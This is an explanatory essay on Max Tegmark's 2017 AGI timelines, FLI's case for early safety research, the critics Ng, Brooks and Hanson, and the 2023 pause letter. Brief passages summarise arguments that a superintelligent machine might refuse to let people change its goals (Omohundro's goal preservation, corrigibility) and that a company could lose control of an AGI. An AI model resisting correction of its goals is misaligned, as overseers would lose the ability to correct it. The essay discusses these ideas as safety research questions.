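# Max Tegmark's 2017 view that superintelligence was decades away and that making it safe might take as long

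## What Tegmark and the Future of Life Institute wrote by 2017

Max Tegmark is a Swedish-American physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who moved from cosmology into machine learning in the 2010s. He co-founded and leads the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from advanced technologies. In 2017 he published *Life 3.0*, a popular book on the future of artificial intelligence. In the book and on FLI's website, he wrote that most people who worried about machines far smarter than people expected them to be at least decades away, but that making them safe might take decades too. He argued against two common reactions, alarm that such machines were nearly here and confidence that they were too remote to think about.

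Tegmark (2017) writes in *Life 3.0* that he founded FLI in the spring of 2014 with his wife Meia Chita-Tegmark, the physicist Anthony Aguirre, the Harvard graduate student Viktoriya Krakovna and Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype. About thirty people came to the first meeting, and they broadly agreed that FLI's first major goal should be to bring AI safety research into the mainstream. This research aims to make AI systems reliably do what people intend and stay under human control. In January 2015 FLI brought leading AI researchers to a conference in Puerto Rico. The organisers kept the press out and chose the least alarming title they could think of. More than 8,000 people eventually signed the open letter that came out of the conference. The AI researchers there also answered a poll on when human-level AI would arrive.

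In the book, Tegmark defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the "ability to accomplish any cognitive task at least as well as humans" and superintelligence as "general intelligence far beyond human level". He treated the move from AGI to superintelligence as a separate step, which might be very quick if an AGI could redesign itself, or might be slow. People who quote him often confuse the two, giving a date for AGI as a date for superintelligence or the reverse.

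### The passage on timelines

The first chapter of the book and the Future of Life Institute's web page *The Top Myths About Advanced AI* share a nearly identical passage headed "Timeline Myths". Further down, the web page includes the words "I sympathize with Rodney Brooks". The first person singular is unusual on an organisation's page and suggests that Tegmark wrote both.

Tegmark begins with how long it will take until machines greatly exceed human intelligence, and he thinks it is a mistake to be confident in either direction. He says people who claim to know that superhuman AI will come this century forget how often technologists have over-promised. His examples include fusion power plants, flying cars and the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth summer project. In that proposal, John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and two colleagues expected ten people to make a significant advance in two months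 on problems such as getting machines to use language or improve themselves.

People who claim to know that superhuman AI will not come have a poor record too. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford called nuclear energy "moonshine", less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction. Tegmark argued that superhuman AI is physically possible because a brain is an arrangement of quarks and electrons that computes, and no law of physics rules out a better one. Rodney Brooks, the roboticist behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, told him in 2014 that AGI would not arrive in Tegmark's lifetime. When Tegmark emailed to ask whether he meant he was 99% sure, Brooks said he was 100% sure.

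Tegmark based his own conclusion on surveys of AI researchers, all of which he thought showed that "the world's leading experts disagree, so we simply don't know."

Tegmark then turned to the myth that people who worry about superhuman AI think it is only a few years away. He wrote that most of those on record "guess it's still at least decades away". He was reporting their guess, and "at least" makes it a lower bound, so it would fit somebody who expected superintelligence in 2300 as well as somebody who expected it in 2045. He didn't count who was on record or report what each had said, so the claim about "most" rests on his acquaintance with the field, which was admittedly wide. The only time estimate he made in his own voice was that many of the safety problems "may take decades to solve", which was his reason for saying researchers should start early.

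Part of the confusion came from the press. Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* called FLI's 2015 letter "remarkably even-handed" and attacked CNET and BBC News for their headlines about it. Tegmark made a similar complaint, writing that a reader who knew Bill Gates's position only from a British tabloid might wrongly suppose that Gates thought superintelligence was imminent.

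Chapter 3 of the book shows that Tegmark's "decades" rested on little calculation. He first considered hardware. Published estimates put the computing power needed to simulate a brain at about 10^17 operations per second, roughly the speed of the fastest supercomputer of 2016, which cost about $300 million. But an AGI need not simulate a brain, and the roboticist Hans Moravec had reached a lower figure by starting from the retina. A computer can match the retina's image processing with about 10^9 operations per second. The whole brain does perhaps 10,000 times as much, which gives 10^13, and a $1,000 computer could do that by 2015. Tegmark concluded that there was no longer a strong argument that hardware was lacking, but nobody knew how far the software had to go. He saw "absolutely no guarantee" of human-level AGI "in our lifetime—or ever", and no watertight argument against it either.

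That leaves both the early and late ends of the range open. The book opens with a short story about the early possibility, in which a company team is secretly on the verge of building a superintelligence while colleagues think of the team as "perpetually decades away" from its goal.

Tegmark's certainty about the timeline varies within the book. In the summary that closes chapter 1, he wrote that the beneficial-AI movement views superhuman AGI as "likely this century". "Beneficial-AI movement" was his name for his own camp, the people who think safety work is needed to secure a good outcome. "Likely this century" is compatible with "at least decades away", since the century had eight decades left in 2017, but it is much firmer than "we simply don't know".

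### One poll, two medians

Both versions of the passage illustrate the disagreement among experts with the Puerto Rico poll, which asked for the year by which human-level AI would be at least 50% likely. The median answer is 2045 on the web page and 2055 in the book. Both add that some researchers guessed hundreds of years or more. A longer Future of Life Institute page, *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, reprints the myths, including the 2045 figure, but says higher up that most researchers at the conference guessed a date before 2060.

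"Before 2060" fits either median. The other two figures contradict each other, and there is no explanation in the web pages or the book's passage. The most likely cause is a slip, since the numbers differ by one digit. A difference in the question could also move a median by ten years. According to AI Impacts' *Some survey results*, earlier surveys had produced medians between 2035 and 2050, while the group's own respondents gave 2057, perhaps because it had tightened the definition of high-level machine intelligence. But a different question would explain the gap here only if the Puerto Rico researchers had answered two, and both versions of the passage describe only one. The gap matters little to the 2017 argument, because 28 years and 38 years are both "decades".

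The difference between 2055 and 2045 matters more to anyone who wants to know whether opinion was already shifting. Researchers at FLI's 2017 conference in Asilomar, California, reportedly gave a median of 2047, which would be a drop of eight years in only two if the earlier figure was 2055, or a slight rise if it was 2045. The Asilomar figure is unconfirmed, and it appears neither on FLI's two pages nor in the book's passage on timelines. It is also easy to confuse with a much better documented 2047 from a separate survey. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reported a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, whose combined forecast gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would outperform humans at every possible task by that year.

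### The graphic and the video

Figure 1.5 of *Life 3.0* illustrates the myths, and Tegmark listed them again in the box at the end of the chapter. The myth about timelines is "Superintelligence by 2100 is inevitable/impossible." In the figure, as in the text, Tegmark responds that superintelligence may arrive in decades, in centuries or never, because the experts disagree.

Another entry matches the running text less well. It combines the fear of evil or conscious machines with the words "and it's just years away". In the running text, the myth was that *worried people think* superintelligence is near, but in this shortened version the myth is that superintelligence *is* near. Denying that is a forecast about the technology, which Tegmark's argument did not support, because if nobody knows when superintelligence will come, nobody can rule out a few years.

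The running text of the timeline passage doesn't contain the slogans that sum up his position: "panic", "plan ahead" and "too early to worry". The closest the chapter comes is saying that techno-skeptics (people who put AGI centuries off) think it "silly to worry about it now", and that starting research early is "prudent". Panic does come up in a video that FLI sponsored on the YouTube channel MinutePhysics after the Asilomar conference. In the transcript on VoiceTube, the host asks when people need to start panicking. Tegmark answers that "most AI researchers think superintelligence is at least decades away", but that the safety research might also take decades. He is still reporting other people's opinion, but now it is that of AI researchers in general rather than of those who worry.

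### The age of the web page

The date of the page's first version is uncertain. The text describes the 2015 conference as a past event, and its overlap with the book suggests that Tegmark wrote both around the same time. A blog copied the longer FLI page in February 2018 as *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence*. The myths were part of that page by April 2019, when Live Forever Club's directory entry, *Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, mentioned them.

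Since then FLI has edited the text around the passage but hasn't changed its substance. It added a note about its staff of more than 35. On the longer page it corrected the misprint "great certainly" to "great certainty". In July 2026 the shorter page still had the misprint, as well as the sentence about worried people who guess that superhuman AI is "still at least decades away". That sentence is in the present tense and has no date beside it, so a visitor in 2026 could easily take it for FLI's current estimate.

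The longer page is out of date, so its timeline should not be read as FLI's current view. In August 2026 it still described FLI's position as "not to impede" AI technology, but to speed up the wisdom needed to manage it by supporting safety research. But FLI had publicly asked in 2023 for a six-month halt to training the most powerful systems, and in 2025 for a prohibition on developing superintelligence.

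### Misquotations

The clearest misquotation is in *What's superintelligent AI?* by Shortform, a publisher of book summaries, which says Tegmark's book holds that superintelligence "likely won't be developed until 2055". That year is the median answer from the Puerto Rico poll, not Tegmark's own forecast, and the poll asked about human-level AGI, which would come before superintelligence. The word "until" is also wrong. Half of the researchers named 2055 or an earlier year, and each was naming the point at which AGI became as likely as not, so the poll doesn't support ruling out AGI before 2055.

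Shortform has also given the opposite impression. Its overview of *Life 3.0* has a section headed "Artificial Superintelligence Might Appear Soon". The word "might" keeps the heading from being false, but "soon" is hard to reconcile with a median of 2055.

Tegmark was also associated with the alarm he was trying to correct. In April 2017, a few months before the book came out, the writer Kevin Kelly published *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* on The Technium. Kelly listed Tegmark with Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and others who thought AI could very likely take people's jobs and resources and that humans would go extinct. He also reported that nine experts on a conference panel all agreed that superhuman intelligence was "inevitable and not far away". In his passage, Tegmark rejects "inevitable" outright. "Not far away" is vaguer, and a panellist who said it may have meant thirty years.

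Tegmark thought safety research was urgent, which a quotation that stops at "decades away" can obscure. In an interview about the book, Vice's *The Divide Between People Who Hate and Love Artificial Intelligence*, he said that some of the questions might take 30 years to answer, and that the research should start right away if there was even some possibility of superintelligence within 30 years.

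## Why start safety research decades early: the 2017 argument and its critics

Tegmark's case for starting early doesn't depend on any particular date for AGI. It has four steps:

1. Nobody can rule out AGI this century.
2. Some of the problems of making it safe may take decades to solve.
3. People may be unable to undo a failure, so they need the solutions before the machine exists.
4. A modest amount of safety research should therefore start now.

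Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made much the same argument in a 2014 World Economic Forum article, *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence*. He wrote that he and the philosopher Nick Bostrom both expected human-level machines later than AI scientists tended to. They still wanted research because they thought a good outcome would probably take several decades of research and coordination, as managing climate change does. So at least two prominent people who worried about AI held the long timelines that Tegmark attributed to most of that group.

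Tegmark told an interviewer in 2015 that the systems people feared might exist in 20, 50 or 100 years. In Scientific American's *Max Tegmark on the Threat of a Robot Takeover*, he compared explaining their danger to explaining the danger of nuclear weapons in 1925. The first atomic bombs were built in 1945, 20 years later, which matches the early end of his range.

### What the hardware estimates show

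The book's case that AGI is possible this century rests partly on two hardware estimates. Tegmark distinguishes the computing power needed to simulate a brain, estimated at 10^17 operations per second, from the power needed for human-level intelligence. Nobody knows the second figure, but Moravec's estimate is 10^13.

To show why the two can differ so much, Tegmark reverses the comparison. A person multiplying 19-digit numbers with pencil and paper manages fewer than 0.01 operations per second, 19 orders of magnitude below the simulation figure. Brains and computers are good at very different work, so copying a brain may be an inefficient way to reproduce its abilities. The simulation figure could also be too low, since some scientists think an accurate copy would have to include individual molecules.

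If Moravec was right, the hardware for AGI was cheap by 2015, but AGI still didn't exist because nobody had written the software. Trends in chip prices can't be used to predict when somebody will. Muehlhauser had also noted that forecasts based on hardware trends have done relatively well, but that human-level AI also depends on algorithmic breakthroughs, which are hard to predict. Tegmark compares the forecaster to a climber who can see only the nearest mountain and doesn't know how many lie behind it. His estimates remove one reason for thinking that AGI must be far off, but they are as consistent with its arrival in ten years as in two hundred.

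### The insurance comparison

The Future of Life Institute and Tegmark both compare safety research to home insurance, which is worth buying if the risk of fire is not negligible, even if a fire is unlikely. This is a good answer to anyone who wants proof that AGI is near before spending anything. Muehlhauser cites a survey in which leading AI scientists put the chance of an "existential catastrophe" at 8% on average if human-level machines were built, and most people would insure a house against an 8% risk.

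The comparison is also weak because insurance pays out after a fire, whereas safety research has to prevent one. A sprinkler system would be a closer match, but nobody knows whether the research will work. Its value is roughly the probability of disaster, times the loss, times the share of the risk that the research removes. Insurance illustrates only the first two factors, and Tegmark's critics also doubted that research done so early would remove much risk. The comparison justifies only a "modest" investment, which was all Tegmark used it for. A more expensive measure would need a stronger case than a non-negligible risk.

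Tegmark argued for acting before an accident because learning from mistakes stops working when one mistake is too large. People learned that way with earlier technologies, inventing fire and then the fire extinguisher, cars and then seat belts. With a sufficiently powerful technology, a single accident could outweigh all the benefits, which is why society spends more on nuclear reactor safety than on mousetrap safety.

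Chapter 7 gives a more specific reason to start early, which is that people might have very little time to give a machine the right goals. While it is much less intelligent than people, it can't fully understand their goals, and once it is much more intelligent, it might not let them change its own. If the machine was improving itself quickly, the period between might last only days or hours, too short to begin and finish a research programme.

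### How long a delay is safe

Tegmark didn't write the timing as a formula, but it is a simple one. Let T be the number of years until AGI, S the years that safety research needs, and d the years people wait before they start. The research is ready in time only if

d + S ≤ T.

Suppose that T is equally likely to be 10, 30, 50 or 100 years and that S is 25. These numbers are illustrative and don't come from Tegmark or any survey.

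| Years until AGI (T) | Start now (ready in year 25) | Wait 20 years (ready in year 45) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | too late | too late |
| 30 | ready | too late |
| 50 | ready | ready |
| 100 | ready | ready |

Safety research that starts now finishes too late in one of the four cases, and research that starts in 20 years finishes too late in two. Waiting changes the outcome only if AGI takes 30 years. If it takes 10, the research is late either way, and if it takes 50 or 100, the research finishes in time either way. An early start therefore helps most when the time until AGI (T) is a little longer than the time the research takes (S), which roughly fits Tegmark's estimate of "decades" for both.

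If T is 5, research that starts today is still 20 years late. The advice to start early is still correct, but it is no longer enough. Only a longer T or a shorter S would help, and the purpose of a pause in development is to lengthen T. Some of the problems would have a later deadline if superintelligence came well after AGI, but Tegmark thought the step from one to the other might be very quick.

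### Do the safety problems take decades?

The value of S has the least support in the book. Chapter 3 divides technical safety research into four areas. Verification checks that software meets its requirements, and validation checks that those were the right requirements. Security protects a system from attackers, and control lets a human operator monitor the system and change what it does.

Tegmark illustrates these areas mostly with accidents. The Ariane 5 rocket exploded 37 seconds into its flight in 1996 because its software handled a number too large for the 16 bits set aside for it. In 1987 the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise left harbour with its bow doors open and no warning light for the captain, and 193 people died. These accidents show how much harm failures can do, but not how many years it would take to prevent them in an AGI. He also gives an encouraging example, in which computer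 scientists mathematically checked a complete operating-system kernel, seL4, against its specification. But he expected verification to get harder as AI systems that keep learning replace conventional software.

The problems in chapter 7, which are how to get a machine to learn human goals, adopt them and keep them, look harder. To learn goals, the machine has to infer them from behaviour, which is ambiguous. An AI that sees a firefighter run into a burning building and save a baby might conclude that she valued his life, or that she was cold and wanted to warm up. To make it possible to get a machine to adopt human goals, some researchers hoped to design one that doesn't care if people switch it off and alter its goals, a property they call corrigibility.

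The AI researcher Steve Omohundro had argued that a machine would protect its goals because changing them would make it less likely to achieve them. Tegmark wasn't convinced. He imagined a machine that is built to get as many souls as possible into heaven and then discovers that there are no souls. He concluded that nobody knew how to build a self-improving AI that was sure to keep human-friendly goals, or whether it was possible.

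All this is evidence that the problems are hard, but not of how long they will take to solve. Tegmark doesn't estimate how much work remains or cite how long comparable problems took. That they were unsolved in 2017 is weak evidence, because by his own account a handful of independent thinkers had done most of the work in the previous decade, with essentially no government funding. Problems that so few people have tried to solve may be hard or merely neglected. Tegmark could fairly say that the work "may take decades", but he was guessing if he meant that as an estimate.

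Nobody has measured S since then either. The economist Li Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) treats safety knowledge as a stock that gradually lowers the danger, so research is never finished. In Gan's numerical scenario, which begins once AI has fully automated software engineering, the final model is about 57 times as dangerous as a regulator's limit allows. Research has to halve the danger almost six times to meet that limit. This takes at least 17.2 months if a laboratory devotes all its computing power to safety, and the regulator allows at most 30 months for development.

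This is much the same condition as d + S ≤ T, with months instead of decades. But the 17.2 months depend on how productive the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, judges safety research to be. If the true productivity is below 57% of the group's estimate, no policy can meet both the limit and the deadline.

S might also have no finite value. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that human values are too underspecified to be a fixed target, and that well-behaved AI systems can still do harm collectively. On that view, no starting date is early enough for a complete solution. The paper accepts that research helps show how models fail, but warns that waiting for a solution could delay other protections society already needs.

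### Ng and Brooks

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, made the best-known objection in a 2015 interview, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*. He said he didn't work on preventing evil AI for the same reason that he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. He thought such an AI might be hundreds or thousands of years away, so far that "I don't know how to productively work on that." He was claiming both that such an AI was very far off and that research done now would achieve little.

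Most people repeat only the comparison with Mars. Ng himself used that version at a San Francisco conference, where, according to Fortune (2016), he added that he didn't object to other people starting committees to study the question. He was more critical when he spoke to Tegmark, telling him that worrying about AI risk could be a harmful distraction that slowed progress.

Tegmark replied that Ng did care about safety and that their disagreement was about timelines, since someone who expects AGI later will naturally work on nearer problems first. This answers only half of Ng's argument, because research could be unproductive even if AGI were 40 years away. The Mars comparison also has a weakness. A planet fills up slowly and visibly, so colonists would have generations to respond, whereas Tegmark was worried about a failure that might leave no time to do so.

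In October 2023, after leaving Baidu, Ng still considered talk of an existential threat vastly exaggerated, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction* (2023).

Rodney Brooks raised a different kind of objection, saying he was "100%" certain that AGI would not come in Tegmark's lifetime. The insurance comparison could apply even if the chance of AGI were 1%, but not if it were zero. Tegmark answered that such confidence had a poor record, citing the Astronomer Royal Richard Woolley, who called talk of space travel "utter bilge" in 1956, the year before Sputnik. Tegmark was then in his forties, so AGI could still have come this century even if Brooks was right. Brooks's claim would have been a reason to wait a decade or two before starting safety research.

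### Hanson's case for waiting

The economist Robin Hanson made the most thorough objection. In *Tegmark's Book of Foom*, his review of the book, he wrote that technology has mostly advanced gradually, and that it has usually made sense to wait for concrete problems to appear before working to prevent similar ones. He saw no general trend towards needing more proactive safety work. He thought nuclear power was a particularly bad example of such a trend, since excessive proactive regulation had arguably killed it. His warning about regulation is fair, but Tegmark had asked for research, which costs much less and involves no bans.

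Hanson mainly objected to the idea that AI would be an exception. He thought Tegmark's argument depended on "foom", in which one small team's system quickly improves itself until it overpowers everybody else. Hanson found little in the book to make that likely. Humans took roughly a million years to take over the world after they learned to talk and reason, and students are famously bad at applying what they learn in one subject to another. Tegmark did discuss slower scenarios, and said that people should be humble about how little they know. But a fast takeoff isn't probable just because people know little, and the window of days or hours depends on a fast takeoff.

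Hanson accepted that the argument worked if its premise was true. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in 2019, he considered a case where AGI arrives all at once and takes two centuries on average. The chance in any one year is then 1 in 200, and he said, "Half-a-percent is pretty high, I guess we better do something". But he didn't expect progress to come in such large lumps, since most innovation consists of many small steps. He thought AI was at least a century away and would give plenty of warning. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a reply to a later post of his, also identifies the speed of takeoff as a major point of disagreement.

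### Research on machines that don't exist yet

Even if AGI arrives suddenly, the case for starting early depends on research done decades ahead being useful. Hanson asked his interviewers to imagine people in the year 1000 trying to deal with nuclear war or social media addiction. He thought they would have known too little to help and would have done better to save their resources for later. Tegmark's comparison was with 1925. Each man chose a gap that suited his own timeline, so neither analogy shows how long the gap is. But Hanson also thought that useful work on future problems usually starts from concrete designs, and there was no design for an AGI in 2017.

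His point fits the timing condition if S shrinks with waiting. Suppose researchers wait 20 years and by then know enough to need only 5 more years instead of 25. They finish in year 25, the same as if they had started at once. Waiting does not delay the finish as long as each year of delay takes at least a year off the remaining work. Gan describes a similar trade-off, in which later research may be more productive and its results have less time to go out of date, but it cannot protect against dangers that come before it.

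Some of the evidence for early work is weaker than it looks. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) points out that the designers of many early internet protocols didn't have security in mind, and that users still suffer the consequences. It also cites an estimate, from a report for the US Department of Defense, that about 75% of safety-critical decisions come early in a system's development. That is a good reason to have safety researchers present when the design begins, but it doesn't show that they need to start decades before development.

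Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) concedes part of Hanson's point, warning that research on future problems may produce safeguards that prove infeasible or unnecessary. It defers work on some risks until there is more evidence, on the expectation that safety research will speed up along with AI, so that researchers can still foresee those risks in time.

Early research may also do harm. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) considers early research unlikely to backfire, but Hanson worried that after years of premature warnings the public would ignore the real one. According to Tegmark's book, shortly before Elon Musk agreed to fund FLI's first research programme, he feared that it might create a false sense of security.

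The best candidates for an early start were problems that ordinary AI systems already had. Tegmark's example was teaching machines to infer what people want from what they do, which would help an eldercare robot long before anybody built a superintelligence. Such work is useful even if AGI is a century away, so Hanson's objection about wasted resources barely applies to it. The objection is much more serious for the problem of making a self-improving machine keep its goals, where researchers had nothing to test their ideas on.

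Training people and building a field also takes years. Hanson said the time to begin is when building the field would take roughly as many years as are left before anyone needs it. That rule is sensible, but following it requires knowing how many years are left, and Tegmark's argument began from the fact that nobody knew this.

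## From decades to years: Tegmark's change of timeline and the 2023 pause letter

In 2018 Tegmark told audiences that most AI researchers expected AGI within decades. By September 2023 he was saying that many experts expected AI to outsmart people at most tasks within a few years. In both cases he was reporting other people's estimates. His own clearest prediction in those years was that AGI would come "in our lifetime".

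### 2018 to 2022

In his 2018 TED talk, *How to get empowered, not overpowered, by AI*, Tegmark contrasted Rodney Brooks, who thought AGI was hundreds of years away, with Demis Hassabis, a founder of the AI company DeepMind, who expected it much sooner. Most AI researchers, he said, expected it "within decades". In his book a year earlier, he had written that most people worried about AI thought superhuman AI was "at least decades away". The two statements are compatible, because superintelligence would come after AGI. But the talk gave an upper bound where the book had given a lower one, so it would have left its audience thinking that AGI was closer.

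In a May 2022 interview for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, Tegmark said he would put most of his money on AGI, "and a fair bit beyond it, in our lifetime", unless something like a nuclear war or an engineered virus came first. Wiblin and Harris (2022) published the interview that July as *Max Tegmark on how a ‘put-up-or-shut-up’ resolution...*. Tegmark was in his mid-fifties, so "our lifetime" meant perhaps the next thirty or forty years for him, and longer for a younger listener. That is only a little firmer than the "likely this century" of 2017. He attributed the estimate of "decades" to polls of researchers, and he still thought the safety problems might take decades to solve.

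He was much gloomier than in 2017, though. FLI had polled researchers in 2015 and followed similar polls since, and he said many things were happening faster than the experts had predicted. One of his examples was PaLM, a Google language model, which correctly named the capital of the state east of the one with "the mountain with the faces on it" after identifying the mountain as Mount Rushmore. Tegmark thought many researchers in 2015 would have called this impossible without a breakthrough in logic-based systems. Instead, companies had taken fairly simple designs and added data and computing power. He called this "the worst-case scenario" because he had hoped that progress would be harder, leaving more time for safety research, and that people would understand the resulting systems.

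Robert Wiblin, the interviewer, asked whether language models would be able to hold insightful conversations if developers just kept improving them. Tegmark answered "Maybe", and said he was hoping for new obstacles. The day before, he had asked a language model to multiply 11 by 13 and it couldn't. He thought such models still lacked the human ability to combine intuition with symbolic reasoning, so there was "still quite a ways to go". He also said it was hard to imagine humanity deciding "to stop for a little bit" to make its AI systems safe, though he called for such a pause ten months later in the 2023 letter.

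### What changed his mind

OpenAI released its language model GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Later that month, a few hours before FLI published the pause letter, Tegmark recorded an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. Tegmark now argued that AGI would arrive much sooner than most AI safety researchers expected.

His first reason was how much a model learns from a very simple task. Developers train a language model to predict the next word in a text. Grammar, facts and some reasoning improve its predictions, so the model learns them without anyone programming them in. In 2017 Tegmark had said nobody knew how far the software had to go. After GPT-4, it seemed that next-word prediction on a large enough scale could cover much of that distance. He compared this with flight. Engineers built aeroplanes about a century before anyone built a convincing mechanical bird, and they may likewise be able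 to match the brain without understanding it.

Tegmark also thought the models were inefficient. Researchers studying their inner workings had found that they store facts, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, in wasteful ways. He expected small fixes to bring large gains, in addition to those from more data and chips. A month later he added that Einstein's brain had been better at physics than GPT-4, though it ran on 12 watts and learned from much less data.

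The brain shows that better designs exist, but not how soon anyone will find them. The hardware estimates in *Life 3.0* couldn't show that either. By 2023, however, researchers had a general system to improve, which they had lacked in 2017, and rich companies were competing to improve it.

Tegmark cited a paper by researchers at Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, who saw "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4. He also cited the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, who thought GPT-4 basically passed the Turing test. These were judgements of what GPT-4 could already do, not forecasts.

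Tegmark's most urgent words about timing did not include a number. In *Connecting AI to the internet is a big mistake*, a clip from the Fridman interview, he makes a conditional prediction about control. He says that if a company creates AGI "very very soon", as a black box that nobody understands, he is very confident that it will lose control.

AI researchers as a group changed their minds later than Tegmark did. AI Impacts surveyed them in 2016, 2022 and 2023 about when machines would outperform humans at every task. The combined forecast was 2061 in the first survey, 2060 in the second and 2047 in the third. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the last two surveys, which probably explains most of the thirteen-year shift in little more than a year. AI Impacts recruited from more conferences in 2023 but kept the wording of the question.

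When AI Impacts worded the question differently in 2023, asking when machines would be able to take over every occupation, the combined answer was 2116. Even 2047 was 24 years away, so "decades" still described the typical researcher's view months after Tegmark had stopped using the word to reassure people.

### What the pause letter asked for

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* is dated 22 March 2023, and newspapers reported it on 29 March. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, immediately and for at least six months. It added that this did not mean "a pause on AI development in general". Companies could keep selling their existing systems and doing research on smaller ones.

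The Future of Life Institute (FLI) wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include "all key actors", but its letter gave no method of verification. Two days after the news broke, FLI suggested in its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) a limit on the total computation used in a training run, as a rough measure of a system's power, but didn't propose a figure. OpenAI had kept GPT-4's training computation secret, so outsiders could not have worked out exactly how much computation would exceed it.

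If the laboratories could not agree on a pause quickly, FLI wanted governments to "step in and institute a moratorium". It did not say how long the moratorium should last or under what law. During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit, to make new systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". FLI also wanted new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks on AI output, liability for harm and public money for safety research. It admitted in the FAQs that all this would take longer than six months, and hoped the pause would build the political will for it.

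The letter gives no date for AGI either. FLI asked whether people should develop minds that might "eventually" outsmart and replace them, a worry that someone with a long timeline could share. Signing the letter is therefore not evidence that a person thought AGI was near. The psychologist Gary Marcus signed it, although he was well known for doubting that language models would lead to AGI.

FLI's staff wrote the letter in consultation with Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI nonprofits. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories on the first day, including Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the heads of two AI companies, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture. Bengio, Russell, the writer Yuval Noah Harari and Tegmark also signed. The total eventually reached 31,810. Someone had shared the letter on social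 media before its release, and pranksters added false names to the first lists. FLI said it then improved its checks and that the names at the top of the list were genuine.

FLI did not ask for all AI development to stop, though people often say it did. The podcast Lever Time said FLI wanted a pause "on all AI experimentation". TIME made a similar mistake in September 2023 and published a correction, which also raised the number of signatories from 3,000 to more than 30,000. *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, from Bengio's institute Mila, described the request correctly on the day the letter was published.

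### "We need more time"

Tegmark (2023) defended the pause in a TIME essay on 25 April, *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*. He compared superintelligence to an approaching asteroid and went through the excuses people gave for ignoring it, including "It won't hit us for a long time."

Under that heading, Tegmark cited Andrew Ng's remark about overpopulation on Mars and wrote that until fairly recently about half of all researchers had expected AGI to be at least decades away. He quoted Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of deep learning, who had shortened his estimate from 20–50 years to "20 years or less" and thought even five years was possible. Tegmark concluded that superintelligence was a shorter-term issue than climate change or most people's retirement planning. The retirement comparison is imprecise, since a 30-year-old may be planning for a retirement 35 years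 away. Hinton's new estimate also allowed for AGI as late as 2043.

Tegmark used the evidence selectively. He twice cited AI Impacts' 2022 survey for its finding that half of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction. He didn't mention that researchers in the same survey expected human-level machines around 2060, which would have supported the people he was arguing against.

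Tegmark relied on two sources for how quickly superintelligence would follow AGI. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected the step to take less than a year. The mathematician I. J. Good had argued long before that designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine better than people at every such task could design a better machine, which could then design a better one still. Some researchers had told Tegmark that language models were unlikely to improve themselves quickly. He replied that Good's argument didn't require the machine to keep the same architecture, and that an AGI could look for a better one. His reply addresses the objection about language models, but not Hanson's more general objection that innovation mostly comes in small steps.

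Tegmark's estimate of the time until AGI had changed since 2017, but the other premises of his argument were the same. He still thought that a failure might be irreversible and that the danger lay in a competent machine with the wrong goals, not an evil or conscious one, and he still rejected the idea that superintelligence was inevitable. The safety problems had not become easier either: "So far, we've failed to develop a trustworthy plan". With AGI perhaps 20 years away or less, starting early was no longer enough, so he concluded, "We need more time."

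Tegmark was consistent in listing distance among the excuses, because in 2017 he had treated "decades" as a reason to start work, never as a reason to wait. The change in what he asked for matters more. The insurance comparison had supported only a modest research budget, and stopping the most valuable projects of several large companies costs far more. In April 2023 his evidence was Hinton's revised guess, a survey about extinction and the surprising abilities of GPT-4. This made a reasonable case for a short pause but was weak evidence that superintelligence would arrive by any particular date.

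In September TIME asked him how the situation differed from what he would have predicted five years earlier. "Power has grown even faster than I expected", he answered, and regulation had been even slower. He had given no forecast of his own in his 2018 talk, so nobody can measure how far off he was. He also said that many experts expected AI to outsmart humans at most tasks "within a few years". As in 2017, he didn't say how many experts. The graphic in *Life 3.0* had treated "it's just years away" as part of a myth, but he was now warning the public that it might be true.

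### Objections

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and others complained that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) was exaggerating what AI could do and drawing attention away from harms it was already causing, such as biased algorithms. This was awkward for FLI, because the first work cited in its letter is a paper Gebru co-wrote on the dangers of large language models. FLI staff replied that they cared about both kinds of harm and had supported rules against present ones, including the European Union's AI Act. They assumed AGI was possible, and "sooner than many expected", but added, "Perhaps we, and many others, are wrong about this." Tegmark was less conciliatory, writing that refusing to discuss superintelligence because it distracts from other problems was like refusing to discuss an asteroid because it distracts from climate change. The analogy persuades only those who already believe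 superintelligence is a real threat. The charge of exaggeration looks much weaker now because later systems went far beyond GPT-4, but the complaint about neglected harms doesn't depend on any forecast.

Other critics doubted a pause could work. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed, and Bill Gates did not think asking one group to stop would solve anything. The loudest objection Tegmark heard was "But China!" FLI answered that six months was too short for rivals to catch up. Tegmark answered that a race to build something nobody can control is a "suicide race" with no human winner. FLI's answer holds only for a short pause. If safety research needs decades, a pause long enough to finish it would also give any country outside the agreement time to catch up.

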